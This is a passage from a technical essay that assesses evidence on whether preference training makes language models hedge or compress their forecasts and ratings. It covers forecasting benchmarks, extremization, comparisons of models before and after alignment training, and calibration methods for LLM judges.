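*AIA Forecaster*, the report from Bridgewater's AIA Labs that calls RLHF the likely source of hedging, makes a stronger case because it measures how much a correction helps. The system runs ten separate forecasts, each with its own news searches, and combines them. It then applies Platt scaling, a method that adjusts probabilities along an S-shaped curve. Developers usually fit the curve to past results, but this system uses a fixed version:

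$$f' = \frac{f^{\,a}}{f^{\,a} + (1-f)^{a}}, \qquad a = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

This multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 1.73. A forecast of 50% doesn't change, and every other forecast moves toward 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. Forecasters call this extremization.

| Original forecast | 5% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the correction | 1% | 19% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 95% | 99% |

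On 498 questions from the public forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, the correction improved the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the coefficient to the other questions in the set gave 0.1071, so the fixed value was close to the best available. Changing the prompt did little to reduce the hedging.

The report describes a larger bias than this. In its example, a model assigns 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. Correcting with a coefficient of 1.73 raises the forecast to only 67%, and reaching 85% would take a coefficient of about 4.3. If errors of that size were typical, 1.73 would be far too small.

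Its two worked examples are also weak evidence of a pull to 50%. In one, OpenAI's o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. The index did rise, but o3 had noted that it rises in about 61% of months, so 60% was a reasonable forecast. In the other, o3 estimated the chance that a swimming record would survive for a month. It calculated a chance above 99% for an ordinary week, allowed for the approaching races in Paris, and then cut its answer from 98% to 97% "to hedge", which makes almost no difference to its Brier score.

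### Why human forecasts need a similar correction

About eight superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, also answered each ForecastBench question, and the AIA team took the median of their forecasts. The coefficient that most improved these medians was 1.72, almost exactly the value used for the AI system. Superforecasters don't go through RLHF, so the need for this correction isn't by itself evidence of RLHF.

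Pooling can explain why human forecasts need stretching away from 50%, because it doesn't account for how separate pieces of evidence add up. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and three people each have a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. The mean and median are both 70%, but someone who had all three pieces would cube the odds of 7 to 3 and arrive at about 93%.

The calibration slope expresses the same point. If $n$ forecasters are each calibrated, their forecasts vary equally, and any two correlate at $\rho$, the average forecast has a calibration slope of

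$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With eight forecasters and a correlation of 0.8, the slope is about 1.2, so the average forecast is too close to 50 per cent even though no individual forecaster's is. If all eight always agree, the slope is 1.

This explanation works less well for the AI system because its ten runs were so similar. A single run scored 0.1182 on average, and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. With squared error, the difference between those scores is the variance of the runs around their mean, so a run typically differed from the mean by only six or seven percentage points. If each run had been calibrated, moving the average away from 50 per cent would have improved the score by roughly 0.0002, but it actually improved it by 0.0064. The individual forecasts must therefore also have been too close to 50 per cent on these questions.

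The AI system's best coefficient, 2.27, was also higher than the superforecasters' 1.72. A coefficient of 2.27 turns a 70% forecast into 87%, while 1.72 turns it into 81%. In this comparison, a bias peculiar to the model could explain at most that difference, and using 2.27 instead of 1.73 improved the score only modestly.

The choice of questions may partly explain why both people's and models' forecasts were too close to 50 per cent. Many questions concerned share prices, the weather or chess ratings over the same few weeks, so their outcomes weren't independent. If the likelier outcome occurred unusually often in that period, stretching the probabilities away from 50 per cent would have improved both sets of forecasts. A coefficient fitted to the questions Halawi and colleagues collected produced a smaller improvement, to 0.1104, which suggests that the right amount of stretching differs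 between question sets.

Neither Halawi and colleagues nor the AIA team compared a model before and after preference training, so their results can't show that RLHF caused the hedging.

### Overconfidence on other questions

Other tests found overconfidence instead. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which resolved in October or November 2025, after the models' training data ended. The models received each question, the rules for settling it and an instruction to be calibrated. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15–32% of the time. Nel lists "RLHF pressure for confidence" among the possible causes, so researchers have blamed the same training for both hedging and overconfidence.

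Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated of the five models and the only one to beat a constant forecast of 40%, the share of questions that resolved "yes". Even so, events it put below 10% happened 19% of the time, and those it put above 90% happened 70% of the time. Its calibration slope, calculated from the figures Nel gives for each range of forecasts, is about 0.6, whereas a pull toward 50% would produce a slope above 1.

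GPT-5.2's very poor Brier score of 0.433 is less reliable and probably too harsh. Nel asked for a yes-or-no answer and for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose. Only one of its 300 figures was below 50%. When its figure was above 90%, its answer was wrong 28% of the time, but the event happened in only 34% of cases, so many of those answers must have been "no". GPT-5.2 was still overconfident, because it was wrong 28% of the time at a stated confidence of about 96%.

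The AIA system did badly without search. On 64 markets that closed in August 2025, it scored 0.3609, compared with 0.1002 when it could search. A system that moved to 50% when it lacked information would score about 0.25, so this one must have made confident mistakes. The extremizing step may have made them worse, since it also pushes wrong forecasts further from 50%.

These results are consistent with a model whose confidence varies too little with how much information it has. Such a model would be underconfident when the news nearly settles a question and overconfident when it has little to go on. A fixed pull toward 50 per cent would make it underconfident in both cases.

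Tests published in 2026 also give mixed results. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, and found that the models' stated probabilities were overconfident. Fitting Platt scaling to earlier questions improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. For an overconfident model, the fitted curve should pull forecasts toward 50 per cent, whereas the AIA system's fixed curve pushes them away from it.

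In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude models and two Qwen models 3,000 Polymarket questions with no access to news. On the later half of the questions, the Claude models scored 0.183–0.192 (lower is better), only slightly better than the roughly 0.216 from always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes. Newer versions did no better than older ones. Li, Li and Cong describe the models as converging on "the same hedged predictions", but they show that the models' errors became more alike, not how close the forecasts were to 50%. Without news, a forecast near the overall share of "yes" outcomes is also sensible.

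In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions that didn't involve forecasting and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, including spatial puzzles and mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. Both models have had preference training, so whatever that training had in common didn't push their stated confidence in the same direction.

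### What forecasters represent but don't state

A model's stated probability may differ from the one its internal activity implies. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further on forecasting. The model answers open questions about future events and states how likely each answer is to be right. Its answers were right 70% of the time when it gave them a 93% probability, and 44% of the time when it gave them 75%. Its stated probabilities below 50% were nearly accurate.

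The researchers trained probes on the model's internal activity to predict whether each answer would be right. Their best-calibrated probe cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.3 to 4.4 percentage points, but it was no better than the model's stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probe therefore improved only the scale of the numbers, which it could have learned from the thousands of marked answers in its training data. In GLM-4.5-Air, a general model from another developer, the probe was better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, so that model's activity held information that its stated confidence did not reflect.

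In both models, the unstated information was mostly doubt. If preference training had led the models to report moderate numbers despite well-founded confidence, the probes should have corrected those numbers upward.

Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than five points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it does between runs. They also made a larger version of the forecaster answer without reasoning, and its confidence on each question was nearly the same as with full reasoning (rank correlation 0.90). The explanation a model writes may not be what produced its number, which is a reason to be careful with o3's remark about hedging on the swimming record.

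### Training on what actually happened

Developers can also train forecasting models on outcomes, without using human preferences. How this affects extreme probabilities depends on the reward.

- A reward for only being right about yes or no gives it the same credit whether it says 60% or 100%, so nothing discourages overconfidence.
- A penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome averages 0.48 if it says 60% and 0.40 if it says 100%, so training favours the extreme answer.
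- The Brier score averages 0.24 if it says 60% and 0.40 if it says 100%, so training favours the honest answer.

Even training on the Brier score can produce extreme forecasts if it goes on too long. Each training question has only one outcome, so a model that memorises it scores best by answering 0 or 100%. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that such answers suggest the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. They recommend safeguards such as ending the training early, and suggest training on the market's probability alongside the outcome. The market's figure is usually less extreme, but a model trained on it alone would struggle to outperform the market.

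Dai and colleagues compared two outcome-trained forecasters with the Qwen3 models they were built from. The table shows the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, in percentage points.

| Model | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B, trained from it | 4.6 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 11.6 |
| OpenForecaster-8B, trained from it | 8.4 | 9.3 |

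On the first set, outcome training cut the gap by about half or more. Since the starting models were overconfident, the training probably did this by making their forecasts less extreme. On Kalshi, the larger forecaster was worse calibrated than its starting model. Platt scaling fitted to Metaculus and Polymarket questions also made both Qwen3 models worse calibrated on Kalshi, so a correction that works on one set of questions can worsen calibration on another.

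## Models compared before and after alignment training

To find out whether preference training pulls ratings toward the middle, researchers need to test the same model before and after that training. Several studies come close, but most of them change more than one stage of training at once or measure something other than a graded judgment.

### Early comparisons with base models

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested 43 models with 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey. Some were base models, and others had gone through instruction tuning, preference training or both. The answers depended heavily on the order of the options, and many models tended to pick whichever option was labeled A. To cancel out this effect, the researchers averaged each model's answers over many orderings.

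After this correction, the base models gave every option about the same probability, whatever the question. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but on average they were still closer to an even split than to the census results. GPT-4 came closest to the census results, but it was closer to them than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

The answer options for most of these questions have no order, so the study can't show a pull toward the middle of a scale. It does show why a base model can be a poor baseline. Suppose a base model gives each triage level a 25% chance for every patient. Its average rating is then 2.5 for both a sore throat and a stroke, and its response slope is zero. Any training that made its ratings depend on the patient would make them look less compressed, even if the same training also made it somewhat underuse the extreme levels,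 A and D.

Random answers can also look like moderate opinions. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models' answers to opinion polls most resembled those of certain groups, including political moderates. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that, of the political groups polled, moderates spread their answers most evenly across the options. A model that chose at random would therefore resemble moderates more than liberals or conservatives, even if it had no political leaning.

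OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, also from 2023, compared the model's calibration before and after post-training. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, and post-training made the match worse. The comparison doesn't separate preference training from the rest of post-training, and the options in an exam question have no order, so there is no middle option for the model to move toward. Worse calibration also doesn't imply more moderate answers, because a model can become badly calibrated by growing too confident.

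### Fewer different answers

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly. The base and instruct versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B each answered 200 factual questions ten times, and a program grouped answers with similar wording. The ten answers to a question fell into an average of 9.26 groups for the base model and 3.58 for the instruct model. All ten fell into a single group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the instruct model.

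This comparison uses open text instead of ratings, and the two versions differ by all of post-training because Qwen3's developers haven't published a version trained by imitation but not yet on preferences. The size of the gap also depends on the limit of 40 tokens per answer. On 50 of the questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens increased the instruct model's count from 3.02 to 8.30. Longer answers leave more room for differences in wording, so the 40-token result overstates how often the model repeats itself in ordinary use.

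For two other model families, Liu could test the stages separately. The table shows the average number of distinct answers out of ten.

| Stage | Zephyr, built on Mistral 7B | Tülu 3, built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.28 | 9.46 |
| After imitation training | 8.63 | 9.02 |
| After preference training | 8.01 | 9.31 |

Tülu 3's last row also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Liu blames preference training for the loss of variety, mainly because the share of questions where all ten of Zephyr's answers fell into one group rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage. But the average count fell about as much during imitation training as during preference training, and in Tülu 3 it rose again in the final stages. So preference training doesn't always reduce variety, and the reduction can be small when it does.

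A model's answers can also become less varied without moving toward the middle. A model that used to rate the same emergency sometimes C and sometimes D might settle on either one. As with other forms of sharpening, the direction of the shift depends on which answer becomes more likely.

Liu's measure also concerns repeated answers to one question, while compression concerns the ratings of different cases. A model that always gives the same letter when asked again about the same patient can still use all four letters across different patients.

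Losing random variation can, however, make a model look as if it has started to avoid extremes. Imagine a balanced test in which a model's response slope is 0.6. The true levels have a variance of 1.25, so their covariance with the ratings is 0.75. Suppose the patients' average ratings have a variance of 0.60, and random variation between repeated answers adds 0.40. If researchers use one answer per patient, the calibration slope is

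$$\frac{0.75}{0.60 + 0.40} = 0.75$$

If training removes the random variation and changes nothing else, the slope becomes

$$\frac{0.75}{0.60} = 1.25$$

The slope rises from below 1 to above 1, although no patient's average rating changes. Researchers can avoid this mistake by asking the model about each patient many times and calculating the slope from the averages, which gives 1.25 both before and after training.

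### Predicting Taiwanese voters' answers

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, measured the spread of answers across different cases, using a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan after the 2024 elections. Three open-weight language models received each person's basic details and answers to 28 questions, then predicted that person's answers to 14 others. Most of those 14 questions had graded answers, such as four levels of trust in the government or a position from 0 (independence) to 10 (unification with China).

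For comparison, the researchers trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, on other people's answers to the same survey. They also tested versions of the language models with refusal behaviour removed. In the table, a variance ratio below 1 means the predictions varied less than the real answers.

| Predictor | Variance ratio | Exactly right | Variance ratio, refusals removed | Exactly right, refusals removed |
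|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.85 | 51.3% | 0.90 | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.84 | 52.1% | 0.76 | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 47.6% | 0.45 | 45.4% |
| Random forest | 0.72 | 58.3% | – | – |

The random forest never had preference training, yet its predictions were narrower than those of two of the three language models. Much of the narrowing therefore seems to come from the task, because nobody can fully predict a person's opinions from 28 other answers. A simpler statistical model given only people's basic details had a ratio of 0.38. It used a different method, so the comparison isn't exact, but predictions based on less information should be narrower.

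Two of the language models had a wider spread than the random forest and were right less often. Their answers may therefore vary more than their information justifies, which would be the opposite of a bias toward the middle. But the prompts included how the population as a whole had answered each question, which could have widened or narrowed the spread.

Only gpt-oss's ratio rose when the refusals were gone, and some of its extra spread may be error, because the model also became less accurate. If alignment training generally narrowed a model's answers, one might expect all three ratios to have risen.

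Removing a model's refusals doesn't undo its preference training, so the altered model can't stand in for the model before that training. Refusing is only one of the habits that post-training teaches. The altered model still responds like an assistant, follows formatting instructions and keeps whatever preferences it learned among the answers it gives. If raters' choices had trained the model to recommend C instead of D, it would still do so after it stopped refusing requests. Removing refusals can also damage other abilities, as gpt-oss's loss of accuracy suggests.

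The language models did worst on the independence question, where they got 23% of the answers right and the random forest got 56%. Ku and colleagues tentatively suggest that hedging on a sensitive topic may have contributed. But gpt-oss's answers had 1.24 times the spread of people's answers, and Qwen3.5's had 1.12 times. If these two models' answers had clustered in the middle of the scale, they would have been less spread out than people's.

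### Willingness to take risks

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, fine-tuned copies of a Mistral 7B model on sets of about 60 examples of harmless, helpful or honest replies. They trained one copy on all three sets. They then asked each copy how much of $10 it would stake on a bet with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it, and repeated the question after telling the model to love risk or to avoid it. The table shows the average stakes.

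| Fine-tuned on | No instruction | Told to love risk | Told to avoid risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | $6.98 | $6.16 | $5.52 |
| Harmless replies | $5.00 | $5.20 | $0.37 |
| Helpful replies | $4.98 | $5.31 | $1.82 |
| Honest replies | $4.62 | $4.96 | $1.94 |
| All three | $1.82 | $0.99 | $0.65 |

The model trained on harmless replies staked exactly $5 all 100 times when given no instruction, which looks like a move to the middle. Its answers also described it as risk-neutral every time the researchers asked, whereas the starting model's answers had mostly been risk-loving. But when told to avoid risk, it staked almost nothing. The gap between its stakes under the two instructions was $4.83, compared with $0.64 for the starting model, so its stakes covered a wider range. The model trained on all three sets staked little whatever the instruction, which resembles a one-way shift toward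 caution.

The bet has no correct answer, because the average gain is zero at any stake. The researchers' forecasting test is closer to a graded judgment with a known outcome. The models read transcripts in which large US companies discussed their results, then predicted how each company would change its capital spending. The five answers ran from "decrease substantially", scored as −1, to "increase substantially", scored as 1. The researchers split each transcript into passages and averaged the scores.

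The standard deviation of these averages fell from 0.119 for the starting model to between 0.026 and 0.051 for the models trained on one set, and to 0.014 for the model trained on all three. The scoring could explain some of this large drop, because the researchers scored "no information is provided" as 0, the same as "no change". A model that more often reported finding nothing about spending would get scores that were closer together, and for many passages that report may have been right.

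The fine-tuned models' scores also had almost no correlation with the starting model's (0.015 to 0.071). If the training had simply shrunk the same forecasts toward zero, the correlation would have stayed high. Some of the narrower scores were more informative about later spending. The study estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in the score from the model trained on honest replies went with about twice the increase in later spending that a one-standard-deviation rise in the starting model's score did. The scores from the model trained on all three sets had no clear link to later spending.

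*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a later version of the study, extends the fine-tuning to five models that were already assistants. It reports that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduces its appetite for risk by 2–8%. The training was supervised fine-tuning (imitation training), with no reward model or comparison of answers, so these results aren't evidence about preference training. They do show that a small amount of imitation training can make a model more cautious. Someone comparing a base model with a finished assistant might wrongly attribute that caution to preference training.

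*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training, to try to make models choose as a described person would. It reports improvement in how the models handled losses. This suggests that the effect of preference training on risk-taking depends on which answers the training rewards, and that it needn't always produce caution.

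### Inaction in moral dilemmas

People often judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on dilemmas such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

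To find the source of the biases, the researchers compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: one that had only been pretrained, the chat version, and Centaur, which had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that only the chat version showed strong biases. Since Centaur was also fine-tuned, fine-tuning doesn't automatically produce these biases, so the content of the training must matter.

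In an interview with Dolan, Maier attributed the biases to training the model on what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. That may well include preference training, but the chat version also had imitation training, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The outcome was a choice between acting and not acting, and inaction isn't the middle of a scale. In triage, the closest option to inaction is level A, staying at home. Either a bias toward inaction or a pull toward the middle would make a model recommend less urgent care for emergencies, but only a pull toward the middle would make it send the mildest cases to a doctor instead of keeping them at A.

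A bias toward answering "no" could make triage advice more or less urgent, depending on the question. "No" is the less urgent answer when the question is whether a patient should go to the emergency department, but the more urgent answer when it is whether the patient can safely stay at home.

*OMIT the Action* (2026) uses a criterion from Cheung and colleagues that counts a model as showing omission bias only if it chooses inaction under both framings of a dilemma. All eight models tested showed some bias, but the amount varied widely. Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias. The study compares different models, not successive training stages of one model, so it doesn't show where the bias comes from.

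### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Zephyr and Tülu 3 would allow a much more direct test, because their developers have published versions from different stages of training. Researchers could give every version the same triage cases. The most important comparison is between the version after imitation training and the version after preference training. For Tülu 3, researchers would need to use the preference-trained version from just before reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so that this extra stage doesn't affect the result.

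The test could use 100 cases at each of the four levels, covering many illnesses so that none dominates the way asthma did in the ChatGPT Health study. Two separate panels of clinicians should rate the cases so that researchers can allow for errors in the reference ratings, as Sunkavalli did with essays.

With 400 cases, the test could detect quite small changes. Suppose training moves individual cases up and down with a standard deviation of 0.6 levels around the overall trend. The 95% margin of error for the change in response slope would then be about

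$$1.96 \times \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{400 \times 1.25}} \approx 0.05$$

where 1.25 is the variance of the true levels. With only 60 balanced cases, the margin would be about 0.14, and a modest pull toward the middle could easily go unnoticed.

Each version should answer every case many times in several formats:

- a single letter, with the letters assigned to the levels in random order;
- a number from 1 to 4;
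- free text, which judges convert to a level without knowing which version wrote it;
- a probability for each level.

A base model may need a few worked examples to answer in these formats, in which case every version should get the same ones. If preference training moved the multiple-choice answers toward the middle but left the free-text advice unchanged, it would have changed how the model handles multiple-choice questions more than how it judges urgency.

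Comparing published versions still wouldn't show which part of the preference stage caused a change. To find out, researchers could further train three copies of the model produced by imitation training. One would learn from ordinary preference pairs, one from the same pairs with the winners chosen at random, and one by imitating the winning answers. If all three moved toward the middle by the same amount, the raters' comparisons wouldn't be the cause. Researchers should repeat each training run several times, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

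Researchers would also need to check the preference data. They could find pairs in which the two answers recommend different levels of care and count how often raters chose the more moderate one. If raters didn't favor the moderate answer but the model still moved toward the middle, the explanation would have to be something like sharpening.

The next table shows what each kind of change would do to the results, using each case's average over repeated answers.

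| Effect of training | Average rating at A | Average rating at D | Response slope | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a pull toward the middle | Rises | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Makes cases harder to tell apart, but keeps the model calibrated | Rises | Falls | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Makes the model more cautious | Rises | Holds or rises | Usually falls | Could go either way |
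| Removes random variation only | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Teaches the model to use the answer format | Falls | Rises | Rises | Hard to measure beforehand |

The response slope alone can't distinguish the top two rows. The change in the calibration slope matters more here than whether the slope is above 1, because a balanced set of cases raises the slope even for a model with no bias.

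Sharpening could produce the same pattern as the top row, so researchers would also have to look at individual cases. Sharpening should move each emergency's rating toward the level the earlier version already favoured. If training had instead made the model reluctant to use D, ratings would fall even in cases where the earlier version favoured D.

Preference training may affect a model indirectly before the model goes through it, because developers often use an existing assistant to write the sample answers for imitation training. If preference training had taught that assistant to avoid extreme ratings, the new model could learn to avoid them during imitation training, and a comparison that started after that stage would miss the effect. Researchers could check for this by training another copy of the base model on answers written by people.

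## Correcting compressed ratings with ordinal calibration

Developers can sometimes correct compressed ratings without retraining the model. They collect cases that people have already rated and fit a rule that adjusts the model's ratings to match theirs more closely. Ordinal calibration does this while preserving the order of the model's ratings, so if the model rates one patient as more urgent than another, the correction never reverses their order.

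Trying to correct the ratings also helps diagnose the fault, because a correction can work only if the model's output still distinguishes the cases it rated wrongly.

### Why relabelling the letters isn't enough

Suppose a model triages 400 patients, 100 at each level. It answers A for 5% of them, B for 45%, C for 45% and D for 5%.

| Model's letter | Patients | True levels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 at A |
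| B | 180 | 80 at A, 100 at B |
| C | 180 | 100 at C, 80 at D |
| D | 20 | 20 at D |

The model is right about 240 patients, or 60%. Changing every B to A would correct 80 answers but make 100 correct ones wrong, and changing every C to D would do the same. No relabelling can do better than 60%, because the model gives the same letter to patients with different needs.

But a language model also assigns a probability to each possible letter, and these can be averaged by numbering the levels 1 to 4. One patient rated B might have 35% on A, 60% on B and 5% on C, for an average of 1.70. Another patient rated B might have 10%, 75% and 15%, for an average of 2.05. A cut-off at 1.9 would separate the two patients.

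Suppose the developers place cut-offs on this average so that 100 patients fall into each level. At the lower end, 80 patients move from B to A. If 60 of them belong at A, and the same happens at the upper end, accuracy rises to 80%. If the average is unrelated to which B patients belong at A, the 80 are a random selection, and accuracy falls.

| Rule | Share at A / B / C / D | Correct |
|---|---|---|
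| Model's own letters | 5 / 45 / 45 / 5% | 60% |
| Cut-offs on an informative average | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 80% |
| Cut-offs on an uninformative average | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 56% |

Both sets of cut-offs restore the right number of patients at each level, but one of them makes the advice worse. Developers therefore need to check a correction case by case, on rated cases they didn't use to fit it.

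### Cut-offs on a hidden severity score

Cumulative-threshold models, such as the cumulative-logit models fitted to the psychiatric chatbots, treat a rating as a band on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) derives the formula for language models. A case makes an impression on the rater equal to its real value plus random noise, and the rater reports the band into which the impression falls. With noise that follows the logistic distribution, the probability that a case of severity $z$ gets level $k$ or lower is

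$$P(Y \le k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_k - z)}}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the cut-off between level $k$ and the next one up. Subtracting the probability of level $k-1$ or lower leaves the probability of exactly $k$.

Suppose a model's three cut-offs are at −3, 0 and 3, while clinicians' are at −1.1, 0 and 1.1. For a patient of severity 2, the formula gives these probabilities:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
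| Model's cut-offs | 1% | 11% | 61% | 27% |
| Clinicians' cut-offs | 4% | 8% | 17% | 71% |

The most likely level changes from C to D even though the severity score is the same. In the Rasch model, too, a central rater has outer cut-offs that are too far apart.

In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fit such a model in three steps. First, they obtain the probability the language model gives to each score. They then find the severity scores and cut-offs that best reproduce those probabilities. Finally, they use the human ratings to fit the human cut-offs and a factor that stretches or shrinks the severity scale.

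The tests used six real models, 2,780 answers that people had rated on a five-point scale, and 5,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. With 20 to 320 labelled examples, the corrected output was on average more accurate and better calibrated than the raw output across the models. A version that ignored the order of the levels also did well, so the gains don't depend on the threshold formula.

The method assumes that people and the model respond to roughly the same underlying quality. Maia Polo and colleagues found that people rewarded long answers more than the models did, and moving the cut-offs can't correct that difference. Adding length to the formula can, but it changes the order of the cases, so the correction is no longer purely ordinal. Most of the improvement came without such additions.

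### Matching ranks

Quantile matching replaces a model's rating with the human rating of the same rank. If the model gives 30% of cases a 2 or lower, the method looks for the human rating that has 30% of human ratings at or below it. In symbols,

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

where $F_J(j)$ is the share of the model's ratings at or below $j$, and $F_H^{-1}$ finds the human rating at that rank.

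The formula can go wrong when many cases share a rating. In the triage example, 95% of the model's answers are C or lower, and the human rating at that rank is D. All 180 patients rated C would move to D, and accuracy would fall to 55%. Using the middle rank of each group instead would leave all four letters unchanged.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested a streaming version, which updates the two distributions after each new labelled case. Their main comparison used four real models (GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B) and five datasets with human ratings from 1 to 5. They held out 30% of the data for testing.

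| | Median result after quantile matching | Improvement over raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of error | 0.53 | 31% |
| Distance between model and human distributions | 0.26 | 28% |
| Exact matches | 55% | 31% |

The distance in the middle row is the average amount the model's ratings would have to move for the two distributions to match. Stopping after 200 labelled examples left the error about 5–6% above the lowest error in the same run, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% above.

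The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction, so the gains came from adjusting the scale and not from better ordering. The gains can't be used as a measure of compression because they come from correcting every kind of mismatch, including ratings that were simply too generous or too harsh.

Some of the difference between large and small models also came from how they used the rating scale. Averaged over all the correction methods, GPT-OSS-20b's error came within 0.02 of GPT-5's, closing 84% of the original gap.

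On BiGGen Bench, one of the five datasets, no method got close to the average error across all five. Its scoring guide changes from question to question, so a single conversion rule has to cover many different scales. Correction can still help there, since Maia Polo and colleagues improved on raw scores using the same benchmark.

Quantile matching can produce large errors when the model orders cases poorly. If the corrected ratings have the same mean and spread as the human ratings, and the two correlate at $r$, the mean squared error is $2(1-r)$ times the variance of the human ratings. At a correlation of 0.5, the error equals the variance, the same as giving every case the average human rating. The best straight-line correction has an error of $1-r^2$ times the variance, which is a quarter lower at that correlation.

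### Regression and the Bayesian method

Regression-type corrections use the pairs of ratings directly to predict the human rating from the model's. The simplest is a straight line, $\hat y = \alpha + \beta j$, where $j$ is the model's rating and $\beta$ is the calibration slope. A slope above 1 stretches the ratings, and a slope below 1 narrows them. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never goes down, and Platt scaling uses an S-shaped one.

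Because these methods minimise error, they often leave ratings less spread out than human ones. In tests by Subasic and colleagues, isotonic regression cut the median error by 26% but left the distribution of ratings 9% further from the human one than the raw scores were. A hospital that wants the best guess for each patient may need a different correction from one that wants the right number of patients at each level.

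The hierarchical Bayesian method fits a line for each scoring guide but assumes that the lines resemble one another. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, describes it for guides with few labelled examples. Suppose five examples suggest a slope of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.5, while slopes for other guides average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared uncertainty gives

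$$\frac{2.0/0.5^2 + 1.2/0.25^2}{1/0.5^2 + 1/0.25^2} = 1.36$$

As more labelled examples arrive, the estimate relies less on the other guides.

In May 2026, Morandi compared the Bayesian line with a neural flow, a small neural network that can learn a curve. The reference scores came from GPT-4 rather than people, and the model being corrected was simulated with a formula that made those scores harsher and noisier. The test set had 200 items.

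| Correction | Average error, 100 examples | Average error, 1,500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| Bayesian line | 0.356 | 0.359 |
| Neural flow | 0.340 | 0.320 |

The line stopped improving after 100 examples, while the flow kept improving. But the formula included a bend that no straight line can fit, so some of the flow's advantage came from the choice of formula. The experiment also used only one scoring guide, so it didn't test the sharing between guides that makes the method hierarchical.

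It also provides little evidence about compression. The simulated scores were 0.71 points too low on average, and correcting this probably accounts for most of the improvement. The fitted slopes were 0.86 and 0.84, so the correction narrowed the scores. Combined with the correlation of about 0.9, these slopes imply that the simulated scores were spread slightly more widely than the reference scores. Because the regression predicts reference scores from simulated ones, a model that halved every difference would need a slope of 2, not the slope far below 1 that Morandi describes as a sign of compression.

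Scores from real models can also look compressed and still need narrowing. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) had three models score 5,717 answers to questions about images. On a five-point scale, the models scored the worst answers 0.89 to 1.98 points too high and the best ones 0.74 to 1.04 points too low. Combining the average scores at each level with the reported correlations gives calibration slopes of about 0.36 to 0.43. The models distinguished good answers from bad so poorly that the least-squares correction would more than halve the spread of their scores.

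### Scores read from answer probabilities

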